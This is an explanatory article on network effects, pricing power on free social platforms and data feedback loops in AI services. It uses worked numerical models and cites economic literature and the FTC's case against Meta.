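# Network effects and pricing power in social platforms, compared with data feedback loops in AI

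## What network effects, pricing power and data feedback loops are

A social platform is a service, such as Facebook or TikTok, where people post things and look at what others have posted. How useful it is to any one person depends largely on who else is there, which economists call a network effect. An AI service such as a chatbot can be useful to someone who knows nobody else on it, but it may still gain from having many users. Their questions, corrections and choices become data, the company uses the data to improve the product, and the better product draws more people. This is a data feedback loop, also called data-enabled learning, a data network effect or a data flywheel. Both mechanisms reinforce themselves and seem to favour whichever firm is already ahead.

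### Network effects

A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user because other people use it now. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) begins with the standard example, the telephone, whose value to a household depends on how many other households and businesses have one. One telephone alone is useless, and every new subscriber gives all existing subscribers another person to call.

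A messaging app works in the same way, except that it may not connect to its rivals. Telephone companies put calls through to each other's customers, so even a customer of the smallest company can reach everybody, and the relevant network is all subscribers combined. Users of an app that does not connect to its rivals can reach only each other. Katz and Shapiro called the property that separates these cases compatibility. For online services, the usual term is interoperability, a connection between rival services that lets their users reach each other. When services are interoperable, a new user adds value for the customers of every firm, but otherwise the whole gain goes to one network, and its owner may be able to charge for it.

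Both examples are direct network effects, in which users gain from more users of the same kind. In a cross-side network effect, one group gains from the presence of another. *Data-enabled learning* (Hagiu and Wright, 2021) gives the examples of marketplace buyers, who gain from sellers, and phone owners, who gain from app developers. Older writing uses a closely related term, the indirect network effect. For example, the owner of a personal computer gains when other people buy the same type of machine, because software companies then write more programs for it.

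Advertising gives a social platform a cross-side network effect that runs mostly one way. Advertisers gain when there are more users to reach, but few users join for the advertisements, and past some point more advertisements make the service worse. Advertisements can therefore act as a price for users, even when the service is free.

The value of a network depends on other people, so anyone choosing one has to guess what the others will do. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, stressed that these guesses can be self-fulfilling, because users join the network they expect to win and so make it win.

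- **Critical mass** is the share of users above which a network grows by itself and below which it shrinks.
- **Tipping** is the movement of a market towards one dominant network once that network has a lead.
- A **coordination problem** exists when users would all gain from moving to a rival together, but none gains from moving alone.
- **Multihoming** means using several competing services at the same time, as people do who keep two or three messaging apps on one phone. It weakens the pull of the largest network, because trying a small one no longer means giving up the big one.

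### Scale, switching costs and popularity

People often call other advantages of large firms network effects. The most familiar is economies of scale, where the cost of each unit falls as the firm makes more of them. Suppose a newspaper spends £100,000 on reporting and editing an issue. That cost is £10 a copy if it sells 10,000 copies, and £1 a copy if it sells 100,000. A reader may get a cheaper paper because other people buy it, but the articles are the same. Katz and Shapiro described network effects as "demand-side economies of scale", which is accurate but may have encouraged the confusion. Network effects raise what people will pay for a product, whereas ordinary economies of scale lower the cost of supplying it. A social platform can easily have both, since its software is expensive to write and cheap to run for one more person.

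A switching cost is what a single user loses by changing service, whatever other users do. Klemperer gives the example of closing an account at one bank and opening another elsewhere. This would be just as much trouble if every other customer had already moved. By contrast, a loss caused by a network effect would disappear if everybody moved at once. If a whole circle of friends changes messaging app on the same evening, nobody loses touch with anybody, but each person may still face switching costs, such as losing old messages and having to learn a new layout.

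Switching costs and network effects also affect different people. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) summarizes switching costs as giving a seller power over its existing buyers, and network effects as giving it power over others. The classified-advertising site Craigslist relies almost entirely on network effects. *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* (Hagiu, 2024) observes that people can use it without an account and that it has no ratings or reviews that a seller would lose by leaving. Any single user could leave easily, but the buyers and sellers are on Craigslist. Instagram, by Hagiu's account, has both network effects and switching costs.

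People can also use popularity as information. In *Observational Learning*, Cai, Chen and Fang (2009) ran a randomised experiment in a restaurant setting and told some diners which five dishes were the most popular. Demand for those dishes rose by 13 to 20 percent. Drawing attention to dishes without ranking them had no significant effect, so the ranking itself seems to have persuaded people. Fang's explanation, in Duke Today (2009), was that people facing too much information learn from others who had the same choice to make.

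A dish's popularity can signal that it is good, but the food does not get better because more people order it, so such signals are worth separating from network effects. The boundary is partly a convention, since Katz and Shapiro include market share as a signal of quality, in a footnote, among the subtler sources of the effects they were studying. Once a diner has tasted the dish, she learns very little from how many others order it, whereas a messaging app remains useful to her only while other people use it.

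### Pricing power when the service is free

Pricing power is a firm's ability to keep its price above the competitive level, or its quality below it, without losing so many customers that doing so becomes unprofitable. A high price alone does not prove pricing power, because the product may be better or cost more to make.

Competition authorities use a thought experiment based on the same idea to decide which products compete with each other. They imagine a single firm that controls every product in a proposed market and ask whether it could profitably make a small, lasting price rise, typically of around 5 percent. If too many customers would switch to another product, the proposed market is too narrow and should include that product. The test doesn't work for a free service, because raising a price of zero by 5 percent leaves it at zero.

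When a service is free, the usual solution is to test for changes in quality instead of price. A US federal court faced this problem in the antitrust case brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition agency, against Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), the court considered a quality-adjusted price, asking whether a monopolist could profitably make the service worse, for instance with more advertising or weaker privacy, without losing users to alternatives. The European Commission has moved the same way. In its 2024 notice on market definition, it says that firms compete on innovation, quality, security and privacy protection as well as price. *Where Markets Meet Their Boundaries*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that for free services the Commission may replace the price test with one based on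 a small but lasting fall in quality.

A platform that charges its users nothing can still use pricing power in several ways. The most visible is raising ad load, the share of posts shown to a user that are advertisements. Take someone who scrolls through 100 posts a day, 10 of them advertisements. If the platform raises the ad load from 10 to 15 percent and she scrolls as much as before, she sees 15 advertisements. She would have to cut her scrolling by more than a third, to below about 67 posts, to see fewer advertisements than she did at the start. If she cuts it by less than that and advertisers pay the same for each advertisement, the platform earns more. She might well leave altogether if there were an equally good rival, but she may stay despite her annoyance if all her friends are on this platform and nowhere else.

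A platform can also collect more personal data than users would accept if they had a real choice, spend less on the service and let its quality fall, or charge advertisers more. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) argued in its *Online platforms and digital advertising market study* (2020) that consumers end up paying for advertising because its costs go into the prices of goods and services across the economy. On that reasoning, even people who have never had a social media account pay a little towards the platforms' advertising revenue.

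There is disagreement about how far ad load can be treated as a price. The FTC (2025) argued that monopoly law can still apply to a company that charges users nothing, if it can show them more advertisements without losing much of their use. The court ruled for Meta. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC’s Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* reports its reasoning on this point, which was that the volume of advertising is only one aspect of an app's overall quality. The court had a point about the definition, since a feed with more advertisements and much better videos might be better for users overall. Ad load measures the price well when the rest of the service stays the same, which it seldom does on platforms that change every few months. The prices advertisers pay are hard to interpret for the same reason, because the price per advertisement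 may rise when the platform gets better at finding likely customers.

### The data feedback loop

In a data feedback loop, people use a product, and the firm learns from the resulting data how to improve it. The improvement brings in new customers or more use by existing ones, which produces more data. Firms did a slow version of this long before AI. Hagiu and Wright recall in *Is knowledge power?* that companies used surveys and focus groups to improve the next version of a product, a process that could take years. Software that runs over the internet can improve while customers are still using it.

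A data feedback loop can take two forms. In across-user learning, data from some users improve the product for all users. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, give the example of Google Maps, which uses traffic information from its drivers to improve its traffic predictions and so attracts more drivers. New users get the same predictions as long-time users.

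In within-user learning, data from one user improve the product for that same user. Google's Nest thermostat, for example, learns a household's preferred temperatures from how the household sets it. After a few months it may suit that household very well, but neighbours who buy their own Nest get no benefit from what the first one has learned.

Many products do some of each, and Hagiu and Wright put chatbots in this group. A company that runs a chatbot can ask users to rate an answer or choose between two, and use their responses to improve the model for everyone. It can also fit the product to one customer. Hagiu described language models that a business customises for itself. They get better as its employees use them, but those improvements do not pass to the general model that everyone else gets.

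Across-user learning resembles a network effect because each user gains from the others. Within-user learning creates a switching cost that grows with use, since leaving a well-trained thermostat or assistant means training a new one. People in business often call both "data network effects", which obscures the difference.

Network effects can also be mistaken for across-user learning. Travellers who read reviews on TripAdvisor benefit from information that other users supplied, but Hagiu and Wright class this as an ordinary network effect because users are sharing information directly with each other. The site would gain from having more reviewers even if its owner never analysed their reviews.

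The data loop also differs from the learning that economists have long studied in factories, where a firm's unit costs fall as it makes more of a product. The data loop instead raises what customers are willing to pay. A network effect does this too, but in a data loop the firm must also use the data to improve its product. The firm's learning curve is the relation between the amount of data it has and the quality of its product. If the curve goes flat, more users still bring more data, but the product stops improving and the loop stops. Economists have built formal models of data loops, as they have of the value of networks.

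### Users who have left

A network's value comes from the people who are on it now. If all but one user left a messaging app, it would be worth nothing to that person, however many messages it had carried. Data, by contrast, keep their value after the users who produced them have left. Hagiu and Wright point out that in models of learning from data, what a customer will pay depends on past customers as well as present ones, even if the past ones no longer buy from the firm.

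The distinction between network effects and data feedback loops is not perfectly sharp, as the traffic map shows. If all its drivers deleted the app, the firm would still know how slow a given road tends to be on a Monday morning and could sell that knowledge to new drivers, but it would not know about an accident that happened ten minutes ago. Some usage data stay useful for years and some only for minutes, so a firm's past data are worth more in some products than in others.

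The same company can have both network effects and a data feedback loop. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in the Meta case describes how Facebook and Instagram, which once mainly showed people posts from their friends, came to fill their feeds with short videos by strangers. TikTok had built its app around such a feed, using an algorithm that predicts which video each user will want next from what they have done before. According to the court, Americans now spend 17 percent of their time on Facebook and 7 percent of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends. Those friends still form a network, while the recommendations depend on data about behaviour. A rise in profits at such a company could come from either the network or the data.

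The question for a leading firm, then, is whether learning from usage gives it the same protection against rivals, and the same power over price, as a network of users does. Formal models can show which assumptions would make the answer yes, but not how often those assumptions hold. Experiments on users give more direct evidence of behaviour. Researchers have paid people to stay off a platform, and companies run holdout experiments, in which they withhold a feature from a random group of users and compare that group with everyone else. Market and court records show what firms charged and whether rivals entered the market. Researchers have also measured how much search and recommendation improve with more usage data. AI services have a shorter history, but records up to December 2026 show how developers improved their models, what they charged, and how readily customers changed supplier.

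## Theory: how an added user raises value and what a platform can charge

In 1974 Jeffrey Rohlfs, who worked at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, published a theory of demand for services that people want only if others have them. His main example was video calling. Schmalensee (2011), in *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook*, recommends the paper for thinking about social media because Rohlfs's subscribers pay by the month and can leave at any time. In the larger literature that grew up in the 1980s around the work of Katz, Shapiro and others, buyers usually make a lasting choice, such as which kind of video recorder to own, so they have to care about which network will win. Both lines of work start from the network effect, and a small example shows its consequences.

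### Demand for a network

Suppose that a messaging service costs nothing to run and that people differ in how keen they are on it. Each person has a type t, and the types run evenly from 0 to 1. When a share n of the population has joined, a person of type t values the service at 40·t·n euros a month. The keenest person, with t = 1, would pay up to 40 euros if everybody were on it, 20 euros if half the population were, and nothing to be there alone. Someone with t = 0.5 would pay half as much in each case. (Rohlfs used the same example with 100 in place of 40.)

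The keenest people join first, so if a share n has joined, the least keen of them has type 1 − n. She values the service at 40·n·(1 − n) euros and would leave at any higher price. The highest price at which the platform can keep a share n is therefore

p = 40·n·(1 − n)

The price is 3.60 euros when 10 percent of the population has joined, 10 euros when half has, and 3.60 euros again when 90 percent has. It is low for a small network because members have hardly anyone to talk to, and for a very large one because the last people to join place little value on it.

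At a fixed price of 6.40 euros, the equation holds at n = 0.2 and n = 0.8. Both are equilibria, meaning that nobody inside wants to leave and nobody outside wants to join. The empty network is also an equilibrium, since the service is worthless to a lone user. The equilibrium at 20 percent is unstable. If membership slips to 18 percent, only 11 percent of the population still find the service worth 6.40 euros, and once the others have left, nobody finds it worth the price. If membership instead rises to 30 percent, 47 percent of people want to belong, and once they have joined, 66 percent want to. Membership keeps growing in this way until it reaches 80 percent, where it stops because any further user would value the service at less than its price.

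At this price, the critical mass is 20 percent. It rises with the price, reaching half the population at 10 euros, and above 10 euros no network lasts. At 11 euros, nearly three quarters of people would pay if everybody belonged, but the rest would leave. That would make the service worse for those who stayed, so more of them would leave, until nobody was left. Economides and Himmelberg (1994), in *Critical Mass and Network Evolution in Telecommunications*, use "critical mass" slightly differently, to mean the smallest network that can last given costs and market structure, which in this example would be half the population.

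A platform with no costs aims for the highest revenue, which is the price times the number of users. In a country of 10 million people, a monthly price of 6.40 euros with 80 percent of the population using the platform brings in 51.2 million euros a month. The highest possible price, 10 euros, brings in slightly less, 50 million, because only half the population stays. If n is the share of the population using the platform, monthly revenue per head of population is 40·n²·(1 − n). This is highest at n = 2/3, where the price is about 8.89 euros and total monthly revenue is about 59.3 million.

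### What a new user adds for the others

A person deciding whether to join compares the price with her own benefit and ignores what she adds for everyone already there. When the network has 80 percent of the population, the last person to join values her membership at 6.40 euros a month. Her presence is worth another 19.20 euros a month to the other members combined. (Each member of type t gains 40·t euros divided by the size of the population, and adding this up over all members gives 20·n·(2 − n).)

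People deciding whether to join a network don't count the benefit to its other users, an effect economists call an externality. As a result, some stay out even though their joining would do more good than it costs. The standard advice to telephone companies was to charge each new subscriber the cost of connecting him, but Rohlfs argued that the gain to existing subscribers could justify charging less than cost, perhaps far less.

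The owner of a network has a reason to care about this gain, since it can charge more for a more useful service. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued on these grounds that many so-called network externalities are not externalities at all, because ownership and contracts already account for them. In the example, at the revenue-maximising size of two thirds, a new user brings the other members benefits worth 17.78 euros a month. The platform charges everyone the same price and can raise it only by the amount the least keen member gains, because she would leave if it rose further. It therefore collects 8.89 euros, so the argument holds for only half of the benefit. Weyl (2009) showed in *A Price Theory of Multi-Sided Platforms* that, in general, a profit-maximising platform takes into account the benefits to marginal users, who are close to leaving, and disregards any benefit other users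 get beyond that.

The platform stops growing at two thirds of its potential users because it would gain nothing by adding one more. The new user would pay about 8.89 euros, and her joining would let the platform collect 8.89 euros more in total from the others. But she values the service slightly less than current members do, and cutting the price enough to attract her would reduce what they pay by 17.78 euros in total. At this size, the service is worth 118.5 million euros a month to its users before subtracting what they pay, and the platform collects half of that. If the service were free and everybody joined, it would be worth 200 million euros a month.

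### Why platforms start cheap

At a price of 8.89 euros, the platform needs a third of the population to join before it can grow by itself, and nobody wants to be among the first. Rohlfs considered two solutions. The company could give the service away for a limited time to a carefully chosen group, or start with a low price and raise it as the network grew.

The second method works smoothly if the price rises in proportion to membership. Suppose the monthly price is 13.33·n euros, so that it is 13 cents when 1 percent of people have joined, 4 euros at 30 percent and 8 euros at 60 percent. Each person's benefit also rises in proportion to n, so everyone whose type is above one third finds the service worth its price at every stage, and nobody below that ever does. Once a few people have joined, membership climbs to two thirds and the price to 8.89 euros without anyone wanting to leave. Weyl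 calls this kind of price schedule an insulating tariff, because people don't need to guess what others will do.

Along this path members become better off even as the price rises. A member of type 1 pays 2.67 euros for 8 euros of benefit when a fifth of the population has joined, and 8.89 euros for 26.67 euros of benefit at the end. A price rise after a platform has grown therefore does not by itself show that users are worse off.

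Real companies don't know the demand curve in advance, and Schmalensee calls the assumption that they do extremely unrealistic. They also have to fund the years when they charge low prices. Rohlfs warned that reaching the best network size might require temporary but ruinous promotional spending.

A launch is easier in one way than the example suggests, because the example treats all users as interchangeable and most people care about a few contacts. Rohlfs described a population in which each person joins only if three of his five main contacts have joined. Both an empty network and a universal one are equilibria, and there may be many in between, depending on who knows whom. A company can then start with one close group and add others gradually, without winning over a fifth of the country at once. Facebook launched one university at a time, and Schmalensee remarks that this could have come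 straight from Rohlfs's paper.

Schmalensee notes that internet companies often keep the price at zero and add advertising instead. The demand curve still applies, with annoyance in place of money. Suppose everyone finds a given number of advertisements equally annoying. Once two thirds of the population have joined, the platform can show advertisements that bother each user as much as a monthly charge of 8.89 euros would. It earns more from advertising than from a fee if advertisers pay 1.50 euros for each euro's worth of annoyance, but less if they pay 50 cents.

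### Who pays when there are two groups

A social platform is a two-sided business because it has advertisers as customers as well as users. In *The Industrial Organization of Markets with Two-Sided Platforms*, Evans and Schmalensee describe such businesses as serving distinct groups who need each other in some way, and giving them a place to meet. Advertisers need users more than users need advertisers, which largely determines who pays.

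Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole (2003) and Mark Armstrong (2006) built the standard models. Rochet and Tirole's platform charges for each transaction, as a payment card network does, and it has to choose how to split the charge between buyer and seller as well as how large to make it. Armstrong's platform charges people for joining. His result for a monopoly is

price to a member of one group = cost of serving her − benefit she brings to the other group + markup

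The markup is the usual one for a firm with pricing power, large when few customers would leave over a higher price and small when many would. The subtraction is new, and it arises because a platform that drives away a user loses both her fee and what advertisers would have paid to reach her, so it has reason to charge her less.

Suppose a user costs 1 euro a month to serve, advertisers gain 6 euros from being able to reach her, and the markup on users is 3 euros. The formula gives a price of 1 − 6 + 3 = −2, so the platform would like to pay her 2 euros a month. It will usually charge nothing instead, because paying people to open accounts would attract fake users, whom no advertiser wants. But it may spend some of the money on features that attract real users.

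Advertisers pay more because their advertisements annoy users, whereas a benefit to users would lower the price. If an advertisement costs 0.1 cents to show and causes 0.4 cents' worth of annoyance, and the markup is 0.5 cents, the advertiser pays 1 cent. The price would be well above zero even if showing the advertisement cost nothing.

A platform can therefore have considerable pricing power over users even if it charges them nothing. If leaving became harder and the markup on users rose from 3 to 5 euros, the formula would give a price of 1 − 6 + 5 = 0. The platform would no longer have a reason to spend money on attracting users, but they would still pay nothing, so the change would not be visible in the price.

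Social platforms have both this cross-side network effect and a direct one among users. *Asymmetric Platform Oligopoly* (Peitz and Sato, 2025) models competition between unequal platforms with both effects. For a single platform, the two effects push the user's price in the same direction, because each new user makes the service more attractive to advertisers and to other users.

### How fast value grows with size

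In the worked example, each user's benefit rises in proportion to the number of other users. While the network is small, total value grows almost as fast as the square of membership, so doubling membership from 10 to 20 percent of the population multiplies total value by 3.8. Doubling it from 40 to 80 percent multiplies total value by only 3, because later joiners value the network less.

Metcalfe's law is the rule that a network's value grows with the square of its number of users. It is named after Robert Metcalfe, who invented Ethernet, a technology for linking computers. In *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networking*, he recalled putting the rule on a slide in about 1980 to win over early customers. Each member of a network of n people can connect with n − 1 others, which makes n·(n − 1) connections counted from both ends, or roughly n². If all connections are worth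 the same, doubling a network from 100 to 200 users roughly quadruples its value.

According to IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, entrepreneurs and investors accepted the law without question during the internet boom of the 1990s. If value grew with the square of the number of users and costs grew only in proportion to it, a company could pursue growth first and profit later. The magazine later published the best-known criticism of the law, *Metcalfe's Law is Wrong* (Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly, 2006).

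They objected that connections differ in value and that people in a large network never use most of them. They proposed ranking a person's contacts by how much she corresponds with them, and giving the first a value of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, a pattern known as Zipf's law. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows like the logarithm of n, so the value of the whole network grows like n·log n. When a network doubles from 100 to 200 users, the 100 new contacts together add about 0.7 to the value each existing member gets, which is less than the value of 1 she gets from her top contact. The network's total value rises by a factor of about 2.3.

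If each user brought the same value regardless of how many others there were, doubling the number of users would double the network's value. This linear rule suits a television audience, whose members gain nothing from each other. At the other extreme, the computer scientist David Reed based a network's value on the number of groups its members could form, which is about 2ⁿ for n members. By that rule, each new member doubles the network's value, which is implausible for a network with millions of users.

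The price a platform can charge depends on the value per user. When the network doubles from 100 to 200 users, that value doubles under Metcalfe's law, rises by about 15 percent under n·log n and stays the same under the linear rule. If n·log n is right, a large platform gains little power to raise its price by adding more people, though losing many of them could still harm it.

Briscoe and colleagues supported their n·log n rule by pointing out that large networks tend to demand payment before connecting to small ones. Under Metcalfe's law, two networks that connect gain equally, whatever their sizes, because each new link joins a member of one to a member of the other. Under n·log n, the smaller network gains more, about 2.4 times as much when networks of 900 and 100 members connect, which gives the larger one a reason to charge. But a large network might also refuse to connect because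 staying apart keeps a rival small. That motive exists under either rule, so the observation is weaker evidence for n·log n than it looks.

Metcalfe answered that nobody had tested his law numerically and that it applied mainly to small networks approaching critical mass. *Confronting the Limits of Networks*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, quotes his earlier concession that the law might be optimistic for very large networks. The article also points out that an American's telephone would not become much more valuable if everyone in China and India acquired one, and that some users, such as senders of junk email, make a network worse. Each new user could easily add a great deal of value when a network is small and very little once it is large.

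### Tests on company revenue

In 2013 Metcalfe tested his square law on Facebook, using annual revenue as the network's value and monthly active users as its size. The law fitted the data from 2004 to 2013 well. In 2015 Zhang, Liu and Xu extended the test to Tencent, the Chinese company that owns the messaging services QQ and WeChat. They compared the linear rule, n·log n, Metcalfe's law and Reed's law, and found that Metcalfe's law fitted both companies best.

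Two of them, Zhang and Xu, later repeated the exercise with more years of data. *Facebook and Tencent Data Fit a Cube Law Better than Metcalfe's Law* (2023) found that revenue had begun to grow faster than the square of user numbers. The table shows the fitting errors, measured as the typical gap between the fitted curve and actual revenue, as a percentage of the difference between the company's highest and lowest annual revenue.

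| Rule | Doubling from 100 to 200 users multiplies value by | Facebook, 2004–2013 | Facebook, 2004–2020 | Tencent, 2003–2013 | Tencent, 2003–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, n | 2 | 9.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% | 16.9% |
| n·log n | about 2.3 | 9.0% | 14.3% | 12.1% | 16.4% |
| Metcalfe, n² | 4 | 2.7% | 5.7% | 1.2% | 10.9% |
| Cube, n³ | 8 | 6.5% | 2.6% | 7.6% | 8.5% |

A fourth-power rule fit Tencent's full period even better, with an error of 7.7 percent. *Network Effects in Facebook*, which covers 2011 to 2017, also estimated that value per user rose faster than Metcalfe's law implies, and interpreted this as a sign of strong network effects.

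These fits are weak evidence about network effects, because user numbers were rising along with almost everything else about the two companies. A platform whose users get nothing from each other could show the same pattern. If its user numbers grow by 25 percent a year, and its advertising revenue per user does too because advertisers are moving their budgets online, total revenue grows by a factor of 1.25 × 1.25, or 56 percent a year. Revenue is then proportional to the square of user numbers. Faster growth in revenue per user would produce a cube law.

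Something like this probably happened at Facebook. Between 2013 and 2020, its number of users grew by a factor of 2.3 and its revenue by a factor of 10.9. Metcalfe's law would have predicted revenue growth by a factor of only 5.2. Zhang and Xu suggest that the extra value may come from the many groups that users can form. A simpler explanation is that the company became better at selling advertisements, and yearly totals are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

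Tencent's monthly users fell from 1.91 billion in 2018 to 1.89 billion in 2019, while its revenue rose from 45.5 to 54.1 billion dollars. This is hard to reconcile with any of the rules, since in all of them revenue depends only on the number of users and rises with it. Advertising brought in only 18 percent of Tencent's revenue in 2019, and some of the rest came from financial and business services that have little to do with messaging. When Zhang and Xu removed revenue unrelated to the social network, the cube law fitted best for the full period.

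They also allowed for changes in service quality, which they measured by the company's cost per user. This improved the overall fit, but some of the estimated effects in the linear, n·log n and square versions turned negative. Estimates that change sign when one more plausible variable is added are not a sound basis for a law. Costs also grew with roughly the cube of user numbers, so the revenue curve may mostly reflect how quickly the two companies were expanding.

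Revenue is also the wrong thing to measure, because Metcalfe's law is about what users gain, as *Quantifying the economic value of customers' social networks* stresses, and users of a free platform pay nothing for it. A platform that raises its ad load may earn more while its users gain less, and a revenue-based test would count this as growth in the network's value. A better test would compare what people gain from the same service at the same time when different numbers of their contacts are on it.

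## Theory: when a network lead becomes a durable monopoly

The messaging service in the worked example had no competitor. Suppose it is now free and everybody uses it, and another company launches a free service that is 25 percent better. When a share n of the population uses a service, a person of type t values the old one at 40·t·n euros a month and the new one at 50·t·n. The two services don't connect, and each person uses only one. Everybody may stay on the old service even though the average user would gain 5 euros a month if everybody moved.

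### Why nobody moves first

Someone who moves alone loses touch with everyone she talks to. If she expects a share x of the population to be on the new service, it is worth 50·t·x euros to her, and the old one is worth 40·t·(1 − x). The new service is the better choice only if

x > 40/90, or about 44 percent

The t cancels out, so all users, however keen, have the same threshold at which moving becomes worthwhile. This is a pure coordination problem, since there are no switching costs and everyone agrees which service is better.

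Higher quality lowers the barrier only slowly. An entrant that is q times as good as the incumbent needs 1/(1 + q) of the population. If it is twice as good, it needs a third, and it must be nine times as good to need only 10 percent.

Google+ may be a real case of a better network failing to displace an established one. Google launched it in 2011 to compete with Facebook, promoted it heavily, linked it to YouTube and its other products, and closed it in 2019. The economist Joshua Gans argued that Google+ was better than Facebook, but not by enough to overcome Facebook's lead (recounted in Biglaiser, Crémer and Veiga, *Should I stay or should I go?*, 2021). The example holds only if users agreed with Gans about quality, because if most of them thought Google+ was no better, that alone would explain its failure.

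### What people expect the others to do

The threshold depends on where people expect others to be, and early theory was optimistic about those expectations. In a model that Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner published in 1985, users choose between two standards one after another and always end up on the better one. With ten people who each choose once, in a known order, the tenth will move to the better standard if the other nine have. The ninth knows this, so she will move if the first eight have. The same reasoning applies back to the first person, who moves because she knows the rest will follow.

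Real users can join a new network at any time, and Biglaiser and colleagues showed that this gives them a reason to wait. Suppose people hear of the new messaging service at a steady rate over a year, and each moves on hearing of it. The service passes 44 percent after a little over five months. A person of type 1 who moves on the first day gets about 107 euros less from the new service over those months than she would have got from the old one. If the first day were her only chance to join, she would still move, because the old network will be empty within a year. But if she can join whenever she likes, she does better to wait five months while others bear the loss. Everyone else can reason the same way, in which case nobody moves.

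So the incumbent is safer when users have more opportunities to leave. Biglaiser and colleagues reached this result while assuming the beliefs most favourable to moving, so it doesn't depend on users being pessimistic. They also found that an entrant can reduce the incumbent's advantage by committing to admit only a limited number of people, presumably because anyone who waits may find no room left.

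An entrant with enough money can pay people to move. If everyone expects the rest to stay, a person of type t will want 40·t euros a month, the full value of what she gives up. The least keen users are the cheapest to win, and in the example each adds as much to the size of a network as any other user. Paying the least keen 44 percent would cost an average of 8.89 euros each per month, or about 39.5 million euros a month in total in a country of 10 million people. The others would then follow without being paid, and the payments could stop.

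Such spending is worthwhile only if the entrant can earn enough after it wins, so later models follow platforms over many periods. In *Dynamic competition with network externalities*, Halaburda, Jullien and Yehezkel assume that last period's winner is "focal", meaning that people join it whenever joining would be worthwhile if everyone else joined too. If competition ends at a known date and the platforms are patient, the better platform wins. If there is no final date, either platform can dominate indefinitely, even the worse one.

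When quality varies at random from period to period, the platform with the better average quality is more likely to win, even in periods when it is the worse of the two. Halaburda and colleagues found that this becomes more likely as platforms grow more patient, and that the combined welfare of users and firms may fall as a result. A patient leader will spend heavily to keep its lead through a bad period, so people can end up using the worse service during that time.

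Biglaiser and Crémer (2020), in *The Value of Incumbency When Platforms Face Heterogeneous Customers*, found that single-period models generally exaggerate the value of being the incumbent. In an earlier version, *The value of incumbency for heterogeneous platforms*, they had claimed only that the advantage grows little, if at all, when the model moves from one period to many. A natural explanation is that an entrant that wins in one period becomes the incumbent in the next, so it will bid more for users, and the current incumbent has to keep its price down to hold them.

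These models differ on how safe a leader is because they rest on different assumptions about timing and beliefs, and there has been little data to choose between them. Biglaiser and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no econometric evidence on how large the incumbent's advantage is or what determines it.

### Using both services, and the cost of leaving

The 44 percent barrier assumes that each person uses only one service. If people can instead keep both apps, the barrier is lower. Say that running the second app takes time and effort worth 1 euro a month to each person. Someone who adds the new app keeps all her contacts and can reach the people already on it through a better service, which is worth 10·t·x euros to her. Only the keenest people will add it at first, but the critical mass falls to about 11 percent. Above that, the new service grows until about 89 percent of people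 have it. If running the second app took no time or effort, there would be no barrier.

Multihoming therefore makes a durable monopoly less likely, although it doesn't remove the incumbent's advantage. Biglaiser and colleagues found the same in their more general model, and they took it as support for the view that competition authorities should pay special attention to practices that make multihoming harder. An entrant that succeeds through multihoming may not replace the incumbent, since most of the entrant's users still have the old app.

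Switching costs, by contrast, raise the threshold for moving. If moving costs each person the equivalent of 2 euros a month, it rises from 44 to 49 percent for someone of type 0.5. People also no longer agree about the move, because anyone with a type below 0.2 would gain less than 2 euros a month from the better service and so would be worse off even if everyone moved together.

### Strangers and friends

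How easily users can agree to leave a platform together depends largely on whether they know each other. Hagiu attributes the difficulty of coordinating to discovery, meaning how far a platform brings together people who were not already in contact. His example is Craigslist, a classified-advertising site that anyone can leave without losing anything, but that users can't easily leave together. Someone selling a sofa doesn't know who will buy it, and a city's buyers and sellers have no group chat where they could agree to go elsewhere. By Hagiu's figures, Craigslist took in about $660 million in 2021 with 50 employees and a profit margin above 90 percent.

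The video-meeting service Zoom is the opposite case because its users can easily coordinate a move to a rival. People in a meeting usually know each other, or at least the host, who can send everyone a link to a different service. Nobody else's choice matters for that meeting, so a rival can win users one meeting at a time. Hagiu thinks switching costs partly offset this weakness. For instance, a company that has built Zoom into its calendars and meeting rooms has work to redo if it leaves. The platforms he considers best protected, such as Airbnb and Amazon, have both switching costs and users who would find it hard to coordinate a move.

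Strangers can coordinate if they have somewhere else to meet. Hagiu's example is OpenSea and Blur, rival marketplaces for NFTs (digital collectibles recorded on a blockchain). Their traders already belonged to groups on the chat service Discord, where they could discuss switching marketplaces. So Craigslist is protected partly because its users have no such place.

Local clusters of friends help an entrant compete with an incumbent, just as they help a first network get started. A small group can agree to switch quickly, and a person who talks mainly to ten friends will gain from switching once five of them have, even if nobody else in the country uses the new app.

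The same clusters can stop a new network from spreading. Suppose a third of a woman's contacts are in her sports club and the rest are relatives and colleagues. If the whole club moves, the new service has a third of her contacts, which is less than 44 percent, so she stays on the old one or keeps both. An entrant can win many tightly knit groups and still fail to win people who belong to several.

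### Tastes, crowding and newcomers

A market can stay divided when people want different things from a network. A minority of 30 percent will remain on its own service if its members value each contact there more than 2.33 times (0.7/0.3) as much as a contact on the larger network. For a minority of 10 percent, the ratio must exceed 9. Those are large differences in taste, though smaller ones are enough if the minority's members mostly talk to each other.

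Biglaiser and colleagues also found that sufficiently polarised users can settle on different platforms. When differences are milder, the eager users may leave first while the others wait until enough eager users have gone. A divided market limits the leader's share, but it isn't necessarily good for users, because each person ignores how their choice affects the people they leave or join.

A lead is also worth less once people have all the contacts they can use. Suppose a service stops improving once 20 percent of the population has joined, so that a type 1 user gets at most 8 euros of value a month from the incumbent. An entrant that is 25 percent better then matches the incumbent once 16 percent of the population has joined the entrant, instead of 44 percent. Such saturation seems likely wherever people need enough of something and don't mind who supplies it, as with second-hand bicycles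 in one city.

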